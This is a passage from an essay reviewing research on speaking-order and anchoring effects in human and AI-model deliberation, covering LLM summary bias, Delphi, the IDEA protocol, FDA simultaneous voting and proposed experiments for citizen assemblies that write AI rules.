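The example of Ana, Ben and Cleo predicts both patterns. The first speaker had the most weight when the others announced opinions she had already influenced, and the last speaker had the most when everyone read out their original scores. Xu and colleagues' debates resemble the first case because later models built on earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues' list resembles the second because the models wrote their answers before reading any others.

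| Experiment | What a model had read before its first answer | Who gained influence |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | All earlier answers | The first speaker |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen, sequential format | All earlier verdicts | The first speaker, if GPT-4.1 or Gemini came next |
| Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold | The opponent's opening argument | The first speaker |
| Bandaru and colleagues | All earlier speeches | The first partisan speaker, but only in early rounds |
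| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Whoever came last in the list |

This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differed in their models and tasks, and models may give more weight to the end of a long text. A direct test would keep the models and questions the same and vary whether later speakers write their answers before the debate or after reading the earlier answers.

The listener's role may matter too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write at the same time because earlier experiments had found that judges could favor the second speaker. The second speaker can rebut the first, and a judge who only listens doesn't pass on an opinion. In Xu and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the models that listened also voted.

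### Summaries and drafts

Order effects in summaries are the most immediate concern for public consultations, because a model may read hundreds of comments that no official will read in full. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. They then had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared the result with the original speech. A poor match meant the summary had omitted or misrepresented the speaker.

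The models' summaries generally represented middle speakers worst. Two Claude models represented early speakers best, while two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favored late speakers and often left out those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed the least bias. If a model with the same weakness as Phi-4 summarized the tobacco discussion, it might leave out a nurse who spoke sixth out of twelve, even if she had impressed the other participants.

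The researchers didn't shuffle the speeches, so early speakers may have had more important things to say. But that can't be the whole explanation, because some models favored early speakers while others favored late speakers in the same debates.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the bias. Breaking the task into steps worked better. In the most effective version, the model summarized each speech separately, combined the issues, positions, arguments and proposals into four thematic summaries, and wrote the final summary from those. This substantially reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, but it did not reliably help people who had spoken languages other than English.

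Order can bias a summary even when there are only a few inputs. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), summaries of three articles on the same topic resembled the first article most, with no significant difference between the second and third. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions, tested 18 models as summarizers, and identified order bias among other systematic biases. The models also underrepresented minority opinions, which shuffling the comments wouldn't fix.

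Nobody seems to have tested whether the Habermas Machine, or the model that drafted proposals from OpenAI's survey, would write a different draft if it received the same opinions in another order. Organizers could easily test either one by shuffling the opinions, generating another draft and comparing the two, whereas a human facilitator writing a second draft would remember the first. If the drafts differed in substance, participants could see both.

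How much a summary influences readers can also depend on when they see it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of a product's customer reviews either before or after the reviews. Some summaries were positive and others negative, and sometimes they contradicted the reviews. Participants rated the product after each step. The summary swayed them more when it came first, while the reviews had about as much influence in either position. Participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had influenced them more.

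The result suggests that an assembly should read some of the original comments before it reads a model's summary of them, although choosing a dog leash or a camera for a friend is very different from writing a rule about AI. If members read the summary first, it could anchor them without their noticing, and it would pass on any order bias in the model.

### What carries over to people

Some researchers regard model debates as evidence about human groups. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold call them a viable proxy for human deliberation. Xu and colleagues see a close parallel between their results and the behavior of human teams. They cite a 1992 study by Suzanne Weisband of how the first person to advocate a decision affects face-to-face and online groups.

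The effects are almost certainly a different size in people. An earlier verdict multiplied GPT-4.1's odds by 9, left Claude's almost unchanged and halved DeepSeek's, and these experiments don't show which of the three a citizen resembles. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also cite research in which groups of models converged more strongly than groups of people. If models give in more easily than people do, experiments on them would exaggerate the advantage of speaking first.

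People and models can also respond differently to the same arguments. Carro and colleagues showed debates about scientific and technological topics to people and models weaker than the debaters. The share of people who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. The weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some became less accurate. If models can miss arguments that help people correct a mistake, a first speaker's error may last longer among models than in an assembly of people.

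Experiments haven't settled how much speaking order affects human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. Rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The experiment couldn't isolate the effect of speaking order because it used only four stories and the same side always spoke first within each story.

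Order effects have different causes in language models than in people. A model can reread the whole transcript, so it doesn't forget a speech the way a tired participant might. It also doesn't risk embarrassment in front of neighbors, though its training may still make it agreeable. An order effect in models therefore can't show that human memory or social pressure would produce the same result.

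When later speakers repeat the first speaker's opinion, it can be counted more than once, whether the speakers are people or models. The model experiments make this explanation of first-speaker advantage more credible, but they can't show how often people repeat opinions in this way or how well they recognize the repetition.

Model debates are better suited to choosing which experiments to run with people. Researchers could test dozens of speaking orders, group sizes and voting rules on models in a few days, then use human groups to test the few that made the most difference. They would need to include several models that respond differently to earlier speakers, because a design tested only on GPT-4.1 might solve a problem that people don't have.

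## Collecting private opinions before the discussion

Deutsch and Gerard's experiment and the GPT-4.1 debates suggest that people, and at least one model, give in less easily once they have recorded their own answer. Organizers can therefore reduce order effects with little effort by asking everyone for an opinion before anyone speaks. They can collect these opinions in several ways, each of which blocks different causes of order effects.

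### Three ways to ask first

A *silent initial poll* privately records each participant's opinion before any discussion. Organizers can keep the answers to themselves or show them to the group. They can instead have every participant state a position aloud at the start.

If the answers stay private, members still hear one another's opinions in sequence, and later speakers may repeat what they have heard. The poll can prevent this only by making people hold on to their own opinions. It also lets the organizers see when a discussion has silenced someone. In the earlier example, where a group voted twelve to none for a warning, a private poll would have recorded the seven members who opposed it but wouldn't have changed the vote.

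Showing everyone's answers at once should do more. It should prevent most information cascades, because members can see what the whole group thinks instead of inferring it from the first two speeches. It should also stop people from counting one opinion twice, since Cleo would know that Ben's announced score already included part of Ana's. Two dissenters who would have spoken last would each find out that they had an ally. But the display is also a new starting point, which may pull people toward the majority, and a lone dissenter would know for certain that nobody agrees.

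Stating a position aloud commits a person to it publicly, which may help them resist the group later. But speaking order still matters, because the second speaker has already heard the first, and sequential straw polls changed some votes in mock juries. Members could write down their positions and then read out exactly what they wrote. That would keep earlier statements from changing later ones, but it could give the last speaker the advantage instead, as it did for Ana, Ben and Cleo.

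None of these methods removes the pull of a company draft that everyone has already read.

### The Geneva experiment

Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, tested how the opening of a discussion affects the rest of it. On two evenings in March 2012, 122 students in Geneva, 44% of them foreign citizens, discussed whether foreigners who had lived there legally for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. An assembly was revising the canton's constitution at the time.

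Everyone first filled in a private questionnaire. Six of its questions, with answers from 0 to 10, measured support for foreigners' political rights. The researchers randomly assigned the students to twelve groups of nine to eleven people, with four groups for each of three opening rules:

- **Position taken:** members stated a position in their first speech and justified it.
- **No position taken:** members only introduced themselves in their first speech.
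- **Reflection first:** members began with the values, principles and facts that might matter, and took a position after about 40 minutes.

The moderators only managed requests to speak. After about 75 minutes of discussion, the students wrote recommendations and filled in a second questionnaire. They had no briefing and heard no experts.

| Opening rule | Average size of opinion change | Average change in support for extending rights | Gain in factual knowledge | Extra change for each point in the other members' starting median |
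|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position taken | 1.8 | −1.4 | None measurable | 1.14 |
| Position taken | 1.0 | 0.0 | Significant | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Reflection first | 1.2 | 0.1 | Significant | 0.49 (not significant) |

Students in the groups that began without positions changed their opinions most but showed no measurable gain in knowledge. Their opinion changes depended heavily on what the rest of their group had thought beforehand. If the other members' median opinion was one point higher, a student's opinion moved about 1.1 points further toward extending rights. Baccaro and colleagues suspect that pressure to conform caused this.

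Copying can't be the whole explanation, though. Their equation implies that when the other members' median was 6, the average student moved about two points against extending rights. A student who had started at 6 and copied the others would have stayed at 6. Explicit arguments against extending rights made up only about 1% of the speeches in these groups, so it isn't clear why opinions moved in that direction.

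Discussion was better in the groups that began with positions. The researchers coded 1,361 speeches and judged that 91% of those in these groups contributed something relevant, compared with 81% in the groups without positions. Speaking time was slightly less equal in the groups with positions, but the difference was negligible.

All twelve groups had filled in the private questionnaire, so a private record did not by itself prevent group influence. It may still have reduced that influence, but the experiment had no group without the questionnaire for comparison. Deutsch and Gerard's participants wrote down a simple judgement about a line, while the Geneva students rated a political question and then discussed it for more than an hour. A written answer may protect people less in a long conversation, where they hear other people's reasons as well as their conclusions.

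The results are uncertain because each rule had only four groups, so one unusual discussion could have made a large difference. The participants were also university students, who are more used to defending a position than most people are. The difference in group influence between the groups that began with positions and those that did not is a little over two standard errors, and the estimate for reflection first is too imprecise to distinguish from either. Nobody answered the questionnaire twice without a discussion in between, so part of the opinion change may be ordinary inconsistency. The researchers also didn't vary who spoke first, so the experiment doesn't show whether opening rules reduce a first-speaker advantage.

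There are at least two possible reasons why the groups that began with positions resisted group influence. Students who had committed themselves in public may have feared losing face if they changed their minds, or they may have found it easier to weigh the group's opinions once they knew what everyone thought and why. If the first explanation is right, the resistance would be a poor reason to adopt the rule, because someone afraid of losing face will resist good arguments too. Showing opinions without names could keep the benefit of knowing them and remove most of the embarrassment of changing one's mind.

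### The Delphi method and the nominal group technique

The *Delphi method* is a procedure of this kind. It came out of American military research, where the aim was to get forecasts from panels of experts without the problems of a meeting. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, credit a 1963 proposal by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. It works as follows:

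1. Each member answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons.
2. A moderator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names. It may contain the median, the full list of answers, the reasons, or some combination of these.
3. Members consider the summary and answer again in private.
4. The moderator repeats the process until the answers settle or the planned rounds are over, then takes the mean or median of the last answers.

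In the tobacco case, twelve members might rate how readily the assistant should raise ethical concerns. They would then learn that the ratings ran from 1 to 9, read the nurse's and the shopkeeper's reasons without knowing whose they were, and rate the case again. Nobody speaks first, but the moderator still decides which reasons to include in the summary and in what order, so a poor summary could bring back an order effect.

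Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that Delphi panels still face both normative and informational pressure to agree, even though their members are anonymous. For example, members may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status, even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

The *nominal group technique* brings people into one room but delays their conversation. Its name refers to the first stage, when the members are a group in name only:

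1. Everyone writes down ideas in silence.
2. Members take turns reading out one idea each, and a facilitator lists the ideas where everyone can see them. Nobody comments yet.
3. The group discusses the ideas one by one, mainly to clarify them.
4. Each member privately ranks or scores the ideas.
5. The facilitator adds up the scores.

The technique works well when a group is producing proposals. Members write down their ideas before anyone speaks, so the first speaker can't steer everyone onto one topic, and a participant with an unusual worry has recorded it before hearing that nobody else shares it. The list and the discussion still have an order. The first item on the list may get more attention, so organizers could shuffle the list for each member before the private ranking.

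### Accuracy or only agreement

Delphi has a fairly good record on questions with correct answers. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed studies that compared it with other methods. Delphi groups beat the combined answers of people working alone in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, and warned that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method.

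The number of studies in which Delphi groups did better doesn't show how large the benefit is or where it comes from. In many of these studies, the people working alone answered once while the Delphi groups could revise their answers, so some of Delphi's advantage may come from the chance to reconsider.

There is also a mathematical reason for caution, because feedback can make every member more accurate without improving the group's answer. For any set of estimates,

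squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of the estimates

Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 4, 8 and 15. Their average is 9, so its squared error is 1. Their individual squared errors average 21.7, and the variance of their guesses is 20.7. If all three see the average and adopt it, each is off by 1 and the variance is zero. Individual guesses are then much more accurate, but the group's average is still 9.

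In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found something close to this. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times in private and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw the group's average, all twelve estimates, or nothing.

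Seeing other people's estimates made the students' own estimates much more alike, but it did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined answer. The true value more often ended up near the edge of the group's range, especially when students saw only the average. The students also became more confident. If an assembly behaved the same way, a company might mistake the members' agreement and confidence for evidence that they had found a better rule.

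Gürçay and colleagues were surprised by this result and designed a similar task that allowed people to exchange reasons. They recruited about 280 American undergraduates, who answered 16 factual questions in private. Two-thirds worked in groups of eight to ten. Group members saw one another's estimates and confidence ratings, discussed each question by text for 90 seconds, and answered again in private. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. People who answered twice alone did not improve significantly on any, so thinking twice does not explain the gain. However, the researchers measured the accuracy of individual members, so some of the gain may come from members moving toward the middle of their group.

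In 2017, a team led by Joshua Becker replied to Lorenz with a much larger experiment that did measure the group's answer. In the experiment, 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food (Becker, 2018, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*). Most were in networks of 40, where they saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and revised their own twice.

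In 13 networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of the estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zurich. But the error of the group's average fell by 10%, and the average member's error by 23%. People whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise less, so they pulled the others toward the truth. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement.

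Other networks had one central member whose estimate reached far more people than anyone else's. These groups became more accurate when that member's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and less accurate when it was on the opposite side. A dominant first speaker could have the same effect on a meeting. Giving everyone's first answer the same visibility would avoid this.

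Equal visibility isn't always best for accuracy. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups were more accurate with equal influence when their first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, and with unequal influence when a few estimates were wildly high. A few huge guesses can distort an average, and giving one member more influence can help because that member probably didn't make one of them. This danger is small when an assembly rates a rule from 0 to 10, because the scale limits how extreme a rating can be.

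A harder problem is that accuracy has no obvious meaning for many of an assembly's decisions. Becker's groups improved because people who were closer to the truth were also more reluctant to change their answers. When the question is whether an assistant should lecture adults, reluctant members may simply be stubborn, and the same process would give them extra influence for no good reason. Delphi feedback could then produce only agreement. Organizers should use it to help people understand one another's reasons, and shouldn't treat a narrower spread of ratings as a success.

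### Talking between two private answers

Delphi's written summaries leave out much of what people gain from conversation. The *IDEA protocol*, named for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", puts a discussion between two private answers. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* and *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describe the main steps:

1. Experts study the question and answer it individually.
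2. They see a plot of everyone's answers without names, and discuss the differences.
3. They answer again in private.
4. The organizers combine the second answers into the group's final estimate.

The IDEA protocol doesn't require agreement. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used it to identify emerging issues, participants tried to agree on what terms meant, but not on their scores. The scores stayed anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. IDEA is a better model than a jury for a group that disagrees about values because it accepts final scores that range from 1 to 9.

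The evidence on accuracy is encouraging, though some of it comes from the protocol's developers. In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, they cite its accurate predictions of which research findings would replicate. In an application closer to the subject of AI rules, 33 specialists from eight countries used the protocol to identify issues involving AI and the enhancement of human performance for *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*. They chose which issues deserved attention but did not write rules for a model.

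IDEA still has a speaking order during the discussion, and Hartmann and Rafiee Rad argue that IDEA's benefits depend heavily on how organizers run that stage. In their simulated groups, the first speaker dominates even though members start with private opinions, but the members never see one another's starting opinions. In IDEA, everyone sees all the first answers before the discussion, which makes it easier to notice when a later speaker is repeating an earlier one, though whether real participants do notice is an open question.

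Meta's forums already had most of this structure, with a private survey before the discussion and another after it. They did not include a step in which the participants in each room saw their group's answers to the first survey.

### What an early opinion costs

Asking people for their opinions before a discussion can make them worse at using what they hear in it. Most of the evidence comes from *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the best option becomes clear only when group members pool their information, as in Stasser and Titus's simulated caucus.

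Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, gave people partial information about several job candidates. Some participants also saw made-up reports of which candidates the other group members preferred. Everyone then received all the facts that the others supposedly had. Those who had seen the reports were less likely to identify the best candidate, mainly because they paid less attention to the new facts. This happened even when one of the other members supposedly favored the best candidate.

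The same thing happened in real conversations. *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes the last of the four experiments, in which 180 students in groups of three chose among three candidates. Groups that began by sharing their preferences were far less successful. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions start this way.

This appears to contradict the Geneva experiment, where the groups that began with positions learned more. One difference is that the Geneva students had to justify their positions, so their opening speeches contained information as well as preferences. Another is that hidden-profile tasks give members misleading information at the start, which makes early preferences unusually harmful. An assembly may be somewhere in between, because its members know different things about smoking, business and software, but nobody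 has distributed that knowledge so as to mislead most of them.

A person's first opinion can mislead them even if nobody else learns it. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave participants information about a hiring decision and then a record of a group discussion that contained all the facts. Most of those whose first information had been misleading still missed the best candidate. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) found that people judge new information more favorably when it fits their existing preference. They estimated that this bias alone would cause almost half of groups to fail such tasks, even if members shared all their information and had no coordination problems.

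People often form a first opinion whether or not anyone asks for it, so these experiments don't show how much harm a poll adds. Writing an opinion down could plausibly strengthen it. If so, a shopkeeper who writes one down would be better able to resist pressure, but also harder to persuade with the nurse's facts.

### What to collect, what to show and when

These costs depend on details that organizers control, and a few choices seem better supported than the alternatives.

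Organizers should collect the first private answer before participants see any company draft, since anchors affect individual preferences quickly. People may know little about the question at that point, so organizers should treat the answer as a baseline and tell participants that some opinions will probably change. A rating from 0 to 10 with a sentence of explanation probably commits people less than a vote for or against. A second private rating, taken after the briefing but before the discussion, would show how far the briefing had moved people. Organizers could also ask how confident each person is, but Bolger and Wright's review is a reason not to show those answers to the group.

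Members should see each other's reasons before they see each other's ratings. Each member could read everyone's reasons without names, in a different random order, so that no one reason comes first for the whole group. The group could then discuss the relevant facts and values before anyone takes a position. The reflection-first groups in Geneva did roughly this. They learned about as much as the groups that began with positions, and group influence on their opinions was not significant. Members can often tell from a reason which side its writer is on, so sharing reasons first would only partly avoid the problem that Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found.

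The organizers should show the ratings before members begin to state their positions aloud. By then, people have heard much of the relevant information, and seeing the ratings means they don't have to guess the group's opinion from the first few speakers. A chart of all the ratings is better than an average, which hides minority opinions and did more harm in the Zurich experiment. After further discussion, members would give a final rating in private.

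Publishing the first and last ratings together would let outsiders see how much opinions had moved, though not whether people had learned something or given in. A company could no longer present a twelve-to-none result without revealing that, for example, seven members had started on the other side.

This sequence takes more time than a show of hands, and its parts come from experiments on different tasks. Nobody seems to have tested whether it weakens a first-speaker advantage. A platform with hundreds of rooms could test this by randomly choosing whether each room's first ratings stay private, are shown to participants immediately, or are shown only after participants discuss their reasons. If speaking order were also random, researchers could compare how far each room moved toward its first speaker's starting opinion. If that movement happens because people count repeated opinions as new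 ones, it should be smaller in rooms where participants saw the ratings.

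## Changing who speaks when

Even after everyone has recorded a private opinion, someone has to speak first. Organizers can choose that person at random or by rank, make the order matter less by having everyone vote at once, or split the participants into many small discussions.

### Drawing the order by lot

In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Cleo start at 9, 3 and 0, and listeners move halfway toward each score they hear. The three can speak in six orders.

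| Speaking order | Group average after one round |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | 5.75 |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | 5.38 |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | 4.25 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | 3.13 |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | 3.13 |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | 2.38 |

The six results average 4, the same as the starting scores. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of each position, so it favors nobody on average. But none of the six orders produces 4, and the typical error in a single group (the standard deviation) is about 1.2 points. If the group adopts a permissive rule whenever its average is above 5, two of the six orders lead to that rule.

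A lottery therefore makes a single assembly fairer without making its result more reliable. Averaging the results of 25 such assemblies would reduce the typical error to about 0.25 points.

With only a few groups, rotating the speaking order works better than choosing it at random. If three groups with these same opinions used the orders Ana–Ben–Cleo, Ben–Cleo–Ana and Cleo–Ana–Ben, each person would speak once in each position, and the three results would average exactly 4. Real groups have different members, so the balance would be rougher. A single assembly can rotate the first speaker from clause to clause, which spreads influence more evenly over the whole document. The result for each clause still depends on who spoke first on it.

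Organizers could also redraw the speaking order each round. Rafiee Rad and colleagues expect this to achieve little except in very small groups, because by the second round everyone has already moved toward the first two speakers. Even with three people, the correction is small. If Ana opens the first round, the scores after it are 6.375, 5.625 and 5.25. Later scores stay within that range, so no second-round order can bring the group back to 4. Reversing the order lowers the average only from 5.75 to about 5.55.

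A lottery for speaking order has a drawback when the question is factual, because the people who know the most sometimes volunteer to go first. It also doesn't prevent a company draft that everyone has read from anchoring the discussion.

### Letting junior members begin

The Sanhedrin's younger judges spoke first in capital cases so that the eldest would not unduly influence them, according to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.4.2*. In other cases, the eldest judge could speak first.

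American military courts had a similar rule. In 1786, St. Clair, Lee and Lawrance's *Report of Congressional Committee* proposed that members of a court-martial vote in turn, beginning with "the youngest in commission". A witness gave Congress the same reason in 1949, explaining that a junior officer who had already heard his superiors' votes might be reluctant to disagree.

A secret ballot makes the junior-first rule unnecessary for the vote itself, as De Giulio (1991) explained in *United States v. Llewellyn*. A convicted soldier had complained that the trial judge forgot to tell the court that its junior member should collect and count the ballots. The appeal court called the counting a clerical task. Voting junior-first had mattered only for procedural questions, which the members decided aloud. The U.S. Code's *Art. 51. Voting and rulings* still requires a secret written ballot on guilt,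 but a 2016 amendment removed its last provision for a junior-first voice vote.

The ballot doesn't prevent a colonel from speaking before a lieutenant in the discussion that precedes it. Having junior members speak first could help, but it shifts influence toward other people instead of making it equal. The reliability rules in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model give a rough idea of the size of this shift. Suppose two junior members move three quarters of the way toward a senior member and halfway toward each other, while the senior member moves a quarter of the way toward them. After one round, the senior member's starting opinion has about 80% of the weight in the group average if that person spoke first and 47% if they spoke last, compared with an equal share of 33%.

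Some people at a public assembly may have extra authority, even though its members have no ranks. Richey and Brosnan randomly assigned 176 strangers to groups of five and, in two-thirds of the groups, appointed one member at random as leader. The groups then tried to solve a well-known logic problem that many people get wrong, and those with a leader tended to adopt the leader's answer. An assembly could therefore ask table leaders, invited experts and company employees to give their opinions last.

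Having junior members speak first works less well when the senior person knows more, because several juniors who agree can silence an expert. Recruiting more able experts doesn't reliably solve this, because in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model a more able committee can herd more and reach a worse decision.

### Voting at the same moment

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medical products. Until 2007, members voted aloud one at a time, and each explained their vote before the next person spoke. At a 1999 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx, the first member the chair called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

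Since August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes after the count. The FDA (2008) wants to know which expert holds which opinion, so its guidance calls for reading out each member's name and vote afterwards. A company consulting ordinary citizens has less need to know who voted which way, so it could keep the ballot secret.

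In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) analyzed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after the change. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in sequence and 29% when they voted simultaneously. Because that drop could have other causes, such as harder cases in later years, the researchers fitted a model in which every member has a private assessment of the drug and some members also take earlier votes into account. The seating plan determined the voting order, which was unrelated to members' education or experience on the committee, so the exact sequence of votes helped identify who was following whom.

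They estimate that about half of the members were willing to let earlier votes override their own assessment. The other half ignored earlier votes, as voters can in Dekel and Piccione's theory. Only about 9% of the sequential votes changed because of earlier ones, since the earlier votes often agreed with the member's own assessment or were too evenly split to outweigh it. The committees averaged about 13 votes per question, so roughly one vote changed per question, which rarely reverses a result but can make a committee look more certain than it is.

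An estimated 55% of temporary members were willing to follow earlier votes, compared with 38% of regular members. This is a concern for public assemblies, where everyone is new. However, laypeople may not be especially easy to sway, since patient representatives had the lowest estimate (32%, though this is imprecise) and education made little difference.

In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou offer another explanation for the drop in unanimity. They examined 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and suggest that members who expect to hear their colleagues vote first have less reason to question them beforehand. After the change, the discussions covered a wider range of topics, judging by how much the words in each meeting varied in meaning. Speaking time became more equal, and the share of questions that members addressed to a named colleague rose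 from 8.0% to 9.9%.

The broader discussions statistically account for a little over half of the fall in unanimity. The rest of the fall is no longer statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out substantial herding. Newham and Midjord's model has no discussion stage, so some of the agreement it attributes to herding may have come from narrower discussions. Herding and narrower discussions are both reasons to prefer the simultaneous vote.

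Decisions may have improved too. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of the 70 reviewed under the old procedure later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of the 145 reviewed under the new one. Those numbers are too small to be conclusive. The evidence is stronger for boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety labels. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, 14 of the 43 reviewed under the old procedure later needed one, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed under the new procedure. This difference remained significant after Chan and Markou adjusted for newer drugs' shorter time on the market.

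All the committees switched at once, so the study has no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest during those years. In its 2008 guidance, the FDA also told chairs to seek every member's opinion before a vote. Better chairing could therefore explain some of the improvement in discussion that Chan and Markou attribute to the voting procedure.

The guidance is not binding, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) has proposed revising it to eliminate sequential voting. Organizers who adopt simultaneous voting should use buttons or written ballots, because people can look around before they raise their hands. Secret voting does not undo earlier persuasion, however, so a member swayed by the nurse's opening speech will still vote the same way.

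### Many small discussions

Splitting participants into separate groups limits how many people any one speaker can influence, and can also improve accuracy. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 5,180 people at a live event. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each of eight factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and agreed on answers to four of the questions, taking one minute for each. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

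The researchers had complete data for 280 groups. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' initial answers. The agreed answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of their members' initial answers, so the benefit depended on combining several discussions. A second chance to answer doesn't explain the improvement, because accuracy improved by less than 3% on the questions that the groups hadn't discussed.

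Discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. Five final answers from different groups were therefore more useful than five from the same group, because they were less likely to share the same error. In a laboratory version with 100 people, participants said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments. They rated following whoever sounded most confident second, which is a reason not to rely on a single group.

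Navajas and colleagues did not vary who spoke first, and their questions had correct answers. Averaging groups' answers to a question of value wouldn't bring them closer to a truth in the same sense, but it would still dilute any influence that affected only one group.

Rafiee Rad and colleagues conjecture that dividing people into subgroups, perhaps reshuffled after each round, would weaken the first speaker's influence, and that more subgroups would weaken it further. They haven't simulated this, but for numerical opinions, the formula for a group of peers supports it. In one discussion among 60 peers, the first speaker's starting opinion has about half the weight in the final consensus. If the 60 are split into twelve separate groups of five, each group's first speaker has about 4%. If starting ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 and the speaking order is random, this split reduces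 the typical gap between the result and the plain average of all 60 ratings from about 1.4 points to 0.3.

Together, the twelve first speakers still have about half the weight. If confident people open every discussion and tend to be more permissive, the result will be biased no matter how many tables there are. Small groups therefore work best when the first speaker at each table is chosen at random.

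Organizers can also lose the benefit when the groups come back together. If one table reports first and the others respond, that table becomes the first speaker for the whole assembly. Organizers could prevent this by having every table submit its conclusions in writing before anyone reads them out.

### Facilitators and speaking queues

There is much less evidence about the people and software that decide whose turn it is to speak. The FDA's advice to draw out every member's opinion is sensible, but no study appears to have separated its effect from that of the new voting procedure. A facilitator who calls on quiet people can reduce confident speakers' advantage, but also gains the power to choose who speaks first.

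Chairs can at least choose when to speak. On the committee that sets US interest rates, Alan Greenspan spoke first and his successor Ben Bernanke spoke last. Speaking last makes it easier for others to disagree with the chair, although always having the last word may give the chair a different advantage.

A first-come queue, like the one in Meta's forums, is easy to understand but lets the quickest person begin. Giving priority to people who haven't yet spoken would spread the later turns more evenly, but it can't affect the first turn, when nobody has spoken. A reasonable compromise is to draw the first three speakers by lot and then open the queue. In the simulations of Rafiee Rad and colleagues, those three positions had almost all of the advantage. People could still reply to one another once the queue opens, which a fixed order makes difficult.

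The *stepladder technique* goes further by controlling when people join the discussion. Two members begin, and the others join one at a time, each giving their own answer before hearing what the group thinks. In Rogelberg and O'Connor's (1998) *Extending the stepladder technique*, four-person groups ranked 12 items by their importance for surviving a plane crash in winter. Stepladder groups, which had seven minutes of discussion at each early step, produced significantly better rankings than groups that met all at once.

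The technique gives every member one chance to state an opinion that the group hasn't influenced. It doesn't make the discussion that follows equal, since the fourth member may face three people who already agree. It also takes time, because a group of twelve would need eleven steps, or 77 minutes at seven minutes per step, to discuss a single question.

### An experiment for a process on AI rules

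All of this evidence comes from other settings, but a company or research group could test for order effects directly on an existing discussion platform. The tobacco case would suit this test because people disagree about it and the resulting clauses are easy to compare.

1. Each participant privately rates how readily an assistant should raise ethical concerns, from 0 to 10. Software then assigns participants at random to groups of six.
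2. Everyone reads the same briefing and the same two draft clauses, one permissive and one restrictive. Software randomly decides which clause each group sees first.
3. Software also randomly decides whether the member with the highest or the lowest rating speaks first. The other members speak in random order for one round, and then the queue opens.
4. Each group writes a final clause, and its members privately rate the case again.
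5. Readers who don't know which version a group received rate its clause on the same scale.

Researchers randomly assign each group one of two kinds of opening speaker and one of two starting clauses. Each of these options goes to half of the groups, in all four combinations, so the same groups can test the effects of speaker and text separately. Two final clauses may differ in wording without changing what a model does, so researchers could also give each one to a model and count how often the model raises concerns in response to a fixed set of requests.

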